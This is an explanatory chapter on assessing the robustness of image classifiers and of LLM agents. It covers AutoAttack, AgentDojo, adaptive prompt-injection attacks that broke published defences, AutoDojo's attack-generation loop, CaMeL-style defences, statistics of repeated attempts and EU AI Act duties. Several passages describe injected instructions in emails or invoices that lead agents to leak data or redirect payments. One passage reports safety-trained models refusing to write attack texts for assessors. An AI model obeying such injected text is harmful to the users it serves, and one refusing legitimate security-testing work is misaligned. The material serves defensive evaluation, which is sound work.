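The first is the fixed step size. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the best point found so far.

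The second is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, giving the first class a probability of 87%. If the designer multiplies all scores by 100, the network's decisions stay the same, but the gradient becomes so small that a computer typically rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein propose a loss that divides the lead of the correct class over the runner-up by its lead over the third class. The ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 before the multiplication and (500 − 300)/(500 − 100) = 0.5 after it.

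AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, a third gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the designers had published in all but two cases, and the difference was more than 10% for 13 classifiers. They recommended it as a "minimal test" for new defences. It remains a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

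AutoAttack is still a fixed set of attacks. Pintor and colleagues ran its two Auto-PGD attacks on seven defences, using 100 images for each. Their own corrected attacks reduced the robustness of all seven defences to almost nothing. The middle column of the table gives the better of the two Auto-PGD results.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original test | Under Auto-PGD | Under the corrected attack |
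|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random changes to the input | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Several different networks | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Detector with an extra class for attacks | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Auto-PGD did about as well as the corrected attack on four defences and clearly worse on three. It does not average over random noise, and it cannot calculate a gradient through JPEG compression, so the researchers had to run it on the undefended network. The complete AutoAttack might have done better, because it includes Square Attack, which needs no gradient. Even so, a designer who relied on Auto-PGD would have measured an accuracy of 51% for JPEG compression instead of 1%.

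RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defences. The paper *RobustBench* describes evaluations of more than 120 image classifiers under fixed budgets. According to RobustBench's software page, one entry, a CIFAR-10 classifier from 2019, has a robust accuracy of 59.53% under a budget of 8 levels per pixel. Every classifier in a category faces the same attacks and budget, so the figures are much easier to compare than those from separate papers.

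Designers can also build defences that pass a fixed test without being more secure. RobustBench therefore accepts results from adaptive attacks, and for each defence it lists the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack result, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains. The leaderboard also flags a defence if its accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient attacks, which is the third check above.

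Some highly ranked models may still be less robust than they appear. Pintor and colleagues ran the unlimited-budget check on six well-regarded defences, most of them from RobustBench, and Auto-PGD failed on at least two of the ten images for each. They did not build stronger attacks, so the models' true accuracy may be lower than reported or about the same.

Attacks also need to be compared with each other. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tests 102 versions of 20 gradient attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. An attack's score compares the area under its security evaluation curve with the area for the best combination of all the attacks tested. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.9 without an attack, and the best combination reduces it to zero at a perturbation of 10 levels. A useless attack would leave an area of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If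 the best combination leaves 4 and the attack being scored leaves 5, its score is (9 − 5)/(9 − 4), or 80%.

When the budget limits the change to each pixel, Auto-PGD scores highest if it is aimed at several wrong classes in turn, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. When the budget limits the number of changed values, σ-zero scores highest, with 98.4% and 99.8% on the same datasets. No attack reached 100% in any category, so assessors should combine several.

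The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. In one category, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in a popular library scored about 26%. By default, the library restarted the attack five times and used up its passes before trying smaller changes. The scores also depend on the nine classifiers in the benchmark and on the attacks available for comparison. An attack that scores 99% is close to the best known on those classifiers, but it may fail against a new kind of defence.

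*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that, as of 2026, adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks. But adversarial training scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not protect against kinds of change that were not included in training.

### Automating the adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) shows that they can be partly automated. Its tool takes reusable parts of known attacks and searches for a combination that suits the defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more successful attacks than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or better on the others.

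Language models might do more, since they can read a defence's code and write a new attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure this. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences of image classifiers and got 51 implementations from 46 papers running. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. The model receives the code, 1,000 images and a budget, and has to return altered images. It breaks a defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half of the accuracy without an attack.

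General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the defence to run, makes it possible to calculate a gradient, tries a single-step attack and extends that attack to many steps. The table includes later scores from the conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

| Attacker | Course defences broken | Defences from papers broken |
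|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Most failures came before the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences from papers to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, and broke 11. None of the models tested in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions missing from that version. The scores date from July 2025 at the latest, and models that are better at programming would probably overcome many of these obstacles. But the agent also never found a remedy when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, which is the part of the work that needed an expert in 2018 and 2020.

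Such an agent is already cheap enough to run on every new defence. In the first version, it cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. A successful attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered images. It does not always discredit the published defence, because Carlini and colleagues simplified some implementations and may have chosen poor settings for others. They suggest building a similar benchmark for defences against jailbreaks, where research on attacks is much younger.

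## Assessing language models and the agents built on them

An image classifier chooses from a limited set of answers, so an assessor can easily tell whether an attack worked. A language model writes free text, and an agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as an email account, also acts on what it reads. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on these systems are harder to define, prevent and measure than attacks on image classifiers, which researchers still cannot reliably prevent. The ICML 2026 version is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

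### Why the results are harder to measure

In image research, limiting the change to each pixel makes sense because the right answer depends on the image. An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog hasn't fooled the classifier. Developers trying to prevent jailbreaks want the model never to give harmful help, whatever the user writes, so any text of any length can be an attack. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model. But a user who pastes in a dangerous text and gets the model to repeat it has gained nothing, even though the output is harmful.

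Without an agreed way to measure the distance between inputs, an assessor cannot plot performance against the size of the change to an input. The assessor can instead use the number of attempts or the computing time as the attack budget.

Scoring is also harder, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the output for certain phrases, and most later ones ask another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count every answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless one. An attack may also fool both the model and the judge. A defence that uses the same judge to filter its outputs will get a perfect score by construction. When one version of GPT-5.2 did worse on a jailbreak test than an earlier model, OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader and the rest to a real decline.

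An assessor also has to measure how useful the model remains, since a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. Accuracy on a fixed test set is enough for a classifier, but not for a language model, which people use for an open-ended range of tasks.

Many leading models are closed, and their owners update them without notice, often to block a newly reported attack. As with other commercial systems, researchers may then be unable to repeat an experiment and cannot tell whether a later defence is better.

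### Scoring actions instead of words

These problems are less serious for some attacks than for others. People may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, but a program can check whether an agent sent money to a stranger. AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, relies on this. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) describe it in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. A test runs as follows:

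1. The assessor combines a user task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside address.
2. AgentDojo places the attacker's text where an outsider could have written it, for instance in the body of an email.
3. The agent works on the user task with simulated tools.
4. A program inspects the simulated accounts and records whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

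AgentDojo has more than 900 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, covering office work, banking, travel and team chat. It also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to test whether the agent can carry it out at all. Without this check, an agent that can't make bank transfers would look secure against an attacker who tries to get it to make one.

### Static attack sets return

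AgentDojo comes with attack texts that people wrote in advance, and most designers of defences have tested against fixed texts like these. Developers of language models have also relied on static attack sets. In December 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 against "known prompt injection attacks". For jailbreaks, it used the public collection StrongReject, but first removed the examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. Otherwise nearly every model would have had a near-perfect score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests of a newer model, still lists a static jailbreak evaluation, alongside one with multi-turn conversations.

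A static set of old attacks is an easy way to check that a new version has not become worse at resisting them, but it cannot replace an adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had largely forgotten this lesson from image classification. Designers tested their defenses either by reusing old attack texts or by running general attack programs with little computing time and without adapting them to the defense.

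Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks all repeat a loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring them and using the best to improve the next proposals. One version uses the scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning, another uses evolutionary search, and a third follows gradients, which they found unreliable for text. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they considered most likely to work.

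| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions that mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Automatically optimised instructions | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Above 90% |
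| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Test with a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Under AgentDojo's static attacks, the success rate against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had been as low as 1%. For MetaSecAlign, the designers had reported a success rate of 2%. Secrecy gave MELON limited protection, since an attacker who knew nothing about the defence still succeeded three times out of four.

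On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, human participants did even better than the search program, succeeding 100% of the time compared with 69%. But the human figure counts the participants collectively, so the comparison is between one program and a group of people.

The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on its designer's own benchmark. They also assumed a strong attacker. When they attacked filters, for example, their search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider might never see. They set no tight limit on computing time, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. The results refute the claim that these defences are robust, but an operator who wants to know how often ordinary criminals would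 succeed needs a test with a smaller computing budget.

### Automating the adaptive attack

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object that the attacks by Nasr and colleagues are hard for others to repeat because a person often guided them. Their benchmark, *AutoDojo*, generates new attack texts for each combination of agent and defence. The attacker can write in one place that the agent will read, such as a hotel review, but doesn't know which defence the agent has or what the user will ask. The attacker learns only how many attempts succeeded. This is realistic for many attacks. Someone who tries to redirect payments, for example, can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed.

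The score of an attack text x is

S(x) = Σ 1[the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case c, given x],

where the sum runs over a set of user requests c that all lead the agent to read the same text, and the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If five requests lead to the same review and the agent obeys the attacker in three of them, the score is 3. A separate language model looks at the best texts so far and their scores, works out what may have gone wrong, and writes a new one. AutoDojo stops after six rounds and returns the best text it has written.

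Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five main models. On an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped every static attack, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded under AutoDojo. The attack success rate also rose for two other filters, from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% for Protect AI's.

PIGuard has three published attack success rates: 0% under a static attack, 28% under AutoDojo and 71% under the attack by Nasr and colleagues. The tests did not all use the same agents and tasks, but much of the difference probably comes from the threat model. AutoDojo's attacker gets six rounds and a count of successes, whereas the attacker in the 71% test had far more computing time and could see the filter's confidence. An operator worried about opportunistic attackers might plan with the 28% figure. The 71% figure is closer to a worst case, although a better attack could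 exceed it.

A low attack success rate is sometimes due to the model rather than the defence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases without any defence, so every defence added to that agent appeared highly effective. An assessor therefore also has to report the attack's success rate without the defence.

The attack success rate also depended on how much the user left open. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three groups: those that specify everything, those that leave details such as the amount of a bill to be read from a document, and those that leave the action itself open, such as "do all the tasks on my list". With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified cases and 54.2% of the cases with an open action. A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests would therefore underestimate the risk to users who make open-ended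 ones.

AutoDojo does not measure the worst case either. It did worse than the static attack against some weak defences because Ma and colleagues required its texts to differ from its starting texts. They also helped design ROPE, one of the ten defences, so ROPE's good results need independent confirmation.

The measured success rate also depends on the attack used. Hofer and colleagues adapted two automated attacks to 80 combinations in AgentDojo. Against a small open model, a black-box attack, in which one language model writes texts and another scores them, succeeded in 45.2% of cases, while a white-box attack that follows gradients succeeded in only 24.1%. For image classifiers, a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one is a sign that the white-box attack is faulty. Hofer and colleagues likewise attribute the gap to unstable optimisation.

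More capable attacking models wrote more effective attack texts, but some models with safety training refused to write any. An assessor who overlooked these refusals would count them as evidence that the target was secure. Against GPT-5, the black-box attack succeeded only about 5% of the time. Texts developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an assessor cannot reliably test a leading model with attacks made for small ones.

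People may no longer be better than programs at attacking language models. In 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack other models. During training, GPT-Red receives a reward when an attack works, and the models it attacks receive one when they resist and still finish their task. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes the training environment, which imitates web browsing, email, calendars and code editing. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports results from a copy of an earlier prompt injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios absent from its training, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share.

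This doesn't contradict the results of Nasr and colleagues, whose search program had no comparable training. OpenAI used as much computing power for GPT-Red as for some of its largest training runs of this kind. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't exploit its capabilities, which also prevents other researchers from using it to check OpenAI's results or test competing models.

### Guarantees from the software around the model

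Most of the defences above try to make a model recognise or ignore malicious instructions. Another approach is to limit what the agent can do in case the model is fooled. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare this with the remedy for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the input, so that the database would never run the input as a command, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so an agent's developer has to enforce the separation outside the model.

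In CaMeL, a system from 2025, a language model writes a plan based only on the user's request, which keeps untrusted data out of the plan. An ordinary program then carries it out. The program labels each piece of data with its origin and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before every tool call. FIDES, from the same year, labels data as trusted or untrusted and as confidential or public. It passes the labels on to everything derived from the data and also checks them before a tool acts.

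Suppose the invoice company uses such an agent to pay invoices. The plan is to read the invoice, extract the amount and the supplier's name, look up the supplier's bank account and pay. The policy allows payments only to accounts in the company's records, and only up to €5,000 without a purchase order. A supplier hides an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to email the customer list to an outside address. The plan has no step that sends email, so the agent doesn't send the list, even if the instruction fully manipulates the model that reads the invoice. An instruction to pay a different account also fails, because an account number taken from the invoice is labelled "untrusted".

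If the labels and the policy are correct and the software has no errors, no text in an invoice can cause an action that the policy forbids. Unlike the certificates for neural networks, this guarantee does not assume a limit on how much the attacker changes the input, and it holds for a model of any size.

Many harms fall outside the guarantee. The supplier can still bill for work never done, because the policy allows paying a false invoice for €4,900. Text produced for people to read is also unprotected, so an attacker could distort a summary of the month's invoices. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm. It also shows that the system can leak private data indirectly, for instance through whether it stops with an error.

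The labels can be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems usually treat everything the user enters as trusted, even though users sometimes paste text from elsewhere. The deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label them.

Some tasks also require untrusted text to influence an action, such as adding a meeting to a calendar if an email asks for one. The usual safeguard is to have the user approve the action. But people who must approve many actions stop checking them carefully, and an attacker can try to deceive the user instead of the model.

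These restrictions make agents less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence, and its model processed almost three times as much text. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but it reduced the share of completed tasks the most on four of the five models. Two filters, PIGuard and Protect AI's, also cut that share by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless content that the agent needed.

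### An adaptive test of rules on tool calls

Since the proof covers only what the policy forbids, an assessor still has to test the complete system. Narisetty and colleagues did this for Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of rules. The check is an ordinary program, but a language model writes the rules and can extend them while the agent works. In the adaptive attack, they tried to make that model add a harmful action to the list of permitted ones.

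The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers tested eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, pairing each task with every attacker goal in that environment. They ran the test three times. The table shows the average attack success rates.

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
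| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The office tasks don't test Progent, because the agent ignored the attacker in them even without a defence. Leaving them out raises the averages to about 39%, 6% and 4%.

The adaptive attack was weak, since on average it did worse than the standard one. Choosing the better attack for each environment would have given an average of 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their disguised wording made the agent less likely to obey. They say the result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to get around than filters, but does not prove it. Their company builds security tools on this principle.

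Ma and colleagues provide somewhat stronger evidence. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded against Progent in only 7.7% of cases, while against the other four seemingly strong defences it recovered much of the lost attack success. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points in that study. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, the share completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent, perhaps because the small model also had to write the rules. Neither study included an attack that reaches its goal entirely through permitted actions, which is the obvious way around such a defence.

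### What developers and public institutes test

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now report on prompt injection when they release a model. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a separate section on prompt injection. However, the two companies base their published figures on different threat models.

OpenAI tests both direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect attacks, which are hidden in content that a tool returns. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The result for direct attacks is optimistic because OpenAI had trained the model on attacks by GPT-Red. Training against an attacker that keeps learning is better than training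 on a fixed set of attacks, but it gives little assurance about attacks that GPT-Red never discovers.

The same model's robustness score can depend on which channel an attack comes through. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that in the June version of OpenAI's tests, Sol had a perfect score of 1.000 for connectors, which link it to outside services, but 0.910 for function calls.

Anthropic has published results for repeated attacks. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. For adaptive attacks on coding with 200 attempts per scenario, Digital Applied (2026) gives success rates of 0.41% against Claude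 Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8.

| System | Attack | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct, by GPT-Red | Rate per attempt | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive, by the security company Gray Swan | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Prompt injection | 200 | 0% |
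| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Prompt injection | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

Narisetty and colleagues quote the figures for Opus 4.5 from Anthropic. A buyer cannot use this table to decide whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are more secure, because the attackers, tasks and attempts all differ. The table does show that a rate per attempt is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, and that a result for coding is a poor guide to the security of an agent that operates a desktop.

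External benchmarks make models easier to compare. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. But benchmarks change, and Anthropic based its claim that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 partly on a new benchmark.

Public institutes can test a finished product in ways that a benchmark does not. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how experts from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The agent could operate a computer and use websites where the user had logged in. Early access helped the CAISI team understand the system's architecture, and they later attacked the released version.

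The team found two ordinary software vulnerabilities and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack on the model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A benchmark such as AgentDojo would have missed this, because it simulates the tools and does not test whether the software around the model works as intended.

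## What the written assessment must state, and what laws and standards ask for

Buyers and regulators usually know an assessment only through its report, and often read only a single figure from it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* gives an example of how little one figure can show. One comparison of intrusion detectors put random forests, which combine many decision trees, at 99.9% accuracy and two kinds of neural network at 98%. A second comparison ranked deep feed-forward networks first, and a third put recurrent networks first. Each study was careful, but they differed in ways known to change accuracy by more than the gaps between the algorithms. The review therefore advises researchers to state which population a result applies to and under which conditions it would not hold.

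For a security assessment, those conditions include everything the assessor assumed about the attacker. A reader can use the following table to check any published claim.

| Item | What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The model, the software around it, the settings, the test data and the date | Another version may behave differently |
| Attacks considered and excluded | Every candidate attack, with a reason for each exclusion | An attack nobody tried can otherwise pass for one that failed |
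| Attacker | Goal, knowledge and capability | These determine which real attackers the result covers |
| Method | Derivation, certificate or simulation, with its assumptions | A simulation covers only the attacks that the assessor ran |
| Attack budget | Performance at several budgets, from zero to one that breaks the system | Performance may collapse just beyond a single tested budget |
| Number of trials | Tasks, attempts per task, successes and the margin of error | A short test can miss a frequent failure |
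| Checks on attack strength | Which checks the assessor ran, and how the attack was adapted to the defence | The attack may have failed because it was weak |
| Cost to legitimate users | False alarms, failed tasks and delays, with and without the defence | A system that blocks everything stops every attack |
| Remaining risk | Attacks that still work, the likely harm and who accepted it | Someone has to decide whether to use the system anyway |
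| Changes that call for a new assessment | Specific events, and who watches for them | The result expires when its assumptions do |

Suppose a company advertises a filter that "blocks 99% of prompt injections". That rate applies to one attack budget, which the company doesn't state. A buyer doesn't know how often the attackers could try, whether they adapted their texts to the filter, or how many harmless emails the filter blocked.

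Recording why an attack was excluded is useful because the reason may stop applying. The assessor of the invoice classifier excluded model copying because an attacker would need thousands of invoices. If the company later lets suppliers preview the classifier's decisions, readers of the report can see that this reason no longer holds.

Assessors can also exclude attacks without noticing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the component under attack and by how long the attack takes to work. None of the benchmarks it covers tested attacks that build up from one session to the next. Yet in one study that Chu describes, attackers who could only send queries planted entries in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time. An assessor who relies on these benchmarks leaves out such attacks, and the report should mention the omission.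 Chu alone classified the papers, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall gap.

### What a number of failed attempts can establish

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 200 failed attempts, the limit is 1.49%. A good approximation is 3/n, which gives 1.5%.

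Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A success rate of 1% per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The last column of the table applies this formula to the upper limit.

| Failed attempts in the test | Upper limit per attempt | Chance of success in 100 attempts at that limit |
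|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Almost 100% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |

Even if all 200 attacks in a test fail, an attacker given 100 attempts could still have a more than 75% chance of getting through at least once.

The upper limit holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, such as at random from the same collection. It does not apply to an attacker who searches for the best attack. Suppose there are 100,000 ways to word a malicious instruction and 50 of them work. About 90% of tests with 200 random wordings would find none of the 50 and give an upper limit of 1.5%. That limit would be correct, since random wordings succeed only 0.05% of the time, but an attacker who finds one of the 50 can use it repeatedly.

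If an optimised attack fails in all 200 runs, the resulting limit on the success rate applies only to that attack program, with that budget, on similar tasks. A better program might succeed every time.

Attempts are rarely independent either. An average success rate of 1% could mean that the attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding at each attempt on every task, or that the attacker always succeeds on one task in 100 and never on the others. Over 100 attempts per task, the attacker would succeed on about 63% of tasks in the first case and on 1% in the second. Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 lie between these extremes. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. A report should therefore give measured success rates for several numbers of attempts instead of calculating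 them from a single rate.

For the same reason, 200 attempts may contain much less information than they seem to. If an assessor makes ten attempts on each of 20 tasks, and the attempts on a task all succeed or fail together, the test has only 20 independent observations. The upper limit is then 13.9% instead of 1.49%.

Small tests also make weak comparisons. Suppose an attack succeeds on five of 50 tasks without a defence and on two of 50 with it. The success rate falls from 10% to 4%, but the 95% intervals are roughly 4% to 21% and 1% to 14%, so the defence may have made no difference.

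### Why false alarms belong beside the attack success rate

A defence can lower the attack success rate by blocking more inputs, whether or not they are attacks. PIGuard and Protect AI's filter, for instance, stopped many prompt injections but also many legitimate tasks. A reader who sees only the attack success rate cannot tell whether a filter blocks attacks selectively.

False alarms can also weaken security. Of the 20,000 invoices that the company receives each month, about 100 are fraudulent. Suppose a new detector flags 90% of the fraudulent invoices and 2% of the legitimate ones. It flags 90 frauds and 398 legitimate invoices, so fewer than one flagged invoice in five is fraudulent. If the clerks have time to examine only 200 of the 488 and choose at random, they will find about 37% of the frauds instead of 90%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag about 110 invoices,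 and the clerks could examine them all.

An assessor should measure the attack success rate and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, because a designer can otherwise quote the first from a strict setting and the second from a lenient one. The assessor must measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic in realistic proportions. For an agent, the assessor should count refused requests, harmless documents that a filter removed, and unnecessary requests for the user's approval.

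In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build this comparison into a framework for running machine learning systems securely, and measure the trade-off between security and performance on a pedestrian detector. The right balance depends on the use. A mail filter can put a doubtful message in a separate folder, but a car that brakes for pedestrians who aren't there may cause an accident.

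### When a result expires

The invoice company retrains its classifier every month, so any result describes a classifier that the company will soon replace. Repeating the full assessment each month would cost too much. The company can instead run the stored attacks on every new version and develop new adaptive attacks when something important has changed. For this system, the report might list these events:

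- The company adds features, changes the learning algorithm or buys its text-reading program from another firm.
- It raises the amount above which an invoice needs a purchase order. Raising it from €5,000 to €10,000 would double the most that a single supplier could gain in a year, from €120,000 to €240,000.
- It tells suppliers at once whether an invoice will go to a clerk. A dishonest supplier could then test thousands of wordings instead of 24 a year.
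- One group of suppliers grows beyond the share of the training data that the assessor tested.
- Somebody publishes a new attack on similar systems, or the company discovers a real one.

A data scientist who monitors only the classifier would miss a new purchase-order limit or faster feedback, because neither changes the classifier. Somebody has to be responsible for noticing such changes. Zhang and colleagues assign security assessment, testing and incident response to a single role, which makes a change in the payment rules less likely to go unreported.

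### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring software and AI in products such as medical devices. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

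Article 15 requires an outcome but lets the provider choose the test. It specifies neither an attack budget nor an acceptable success rate for attacks. Under the article, the European Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually fill part of the gap. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) compares these provisions with research on machine learning and also finds shortcomings in them.

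The Act is more specific about records. Annex 4 requires the provider to document its testing procedures, test data, metrics and cybersecurity measures, and to keep test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. An inspector can therefore check who ran which test and when, but deciding whether the simulated attacker was strong enough still takes judgement.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because standards were late and national authorities were not set up on time. A system already on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage a provider from redesigning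 a vulnerable system, because a significant redesign would make all the duties apply.

After a "substantial modification" to a system, Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that AI systems change frequently and that the Commission's AI Office is still writing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

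This exception is poorly suited to poisoning. The ring of suppliers in the invoice example poisons the model entirely through scheduled retraining, so a high-risk system with the same design could be poisoned through planned changes alone. Article 15 would still require measures against the attack, but no new conformity assessment would be due. A newly published attack doesn't count as a modification either, although it may be the best reason to test again.

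### What the standards add

A standard can turn the Act's general wording into testable requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a finished standard reflects the law, then cites it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026) reports that the first such citation came in October 2026, for a standard on quality management, not cybersecurity.

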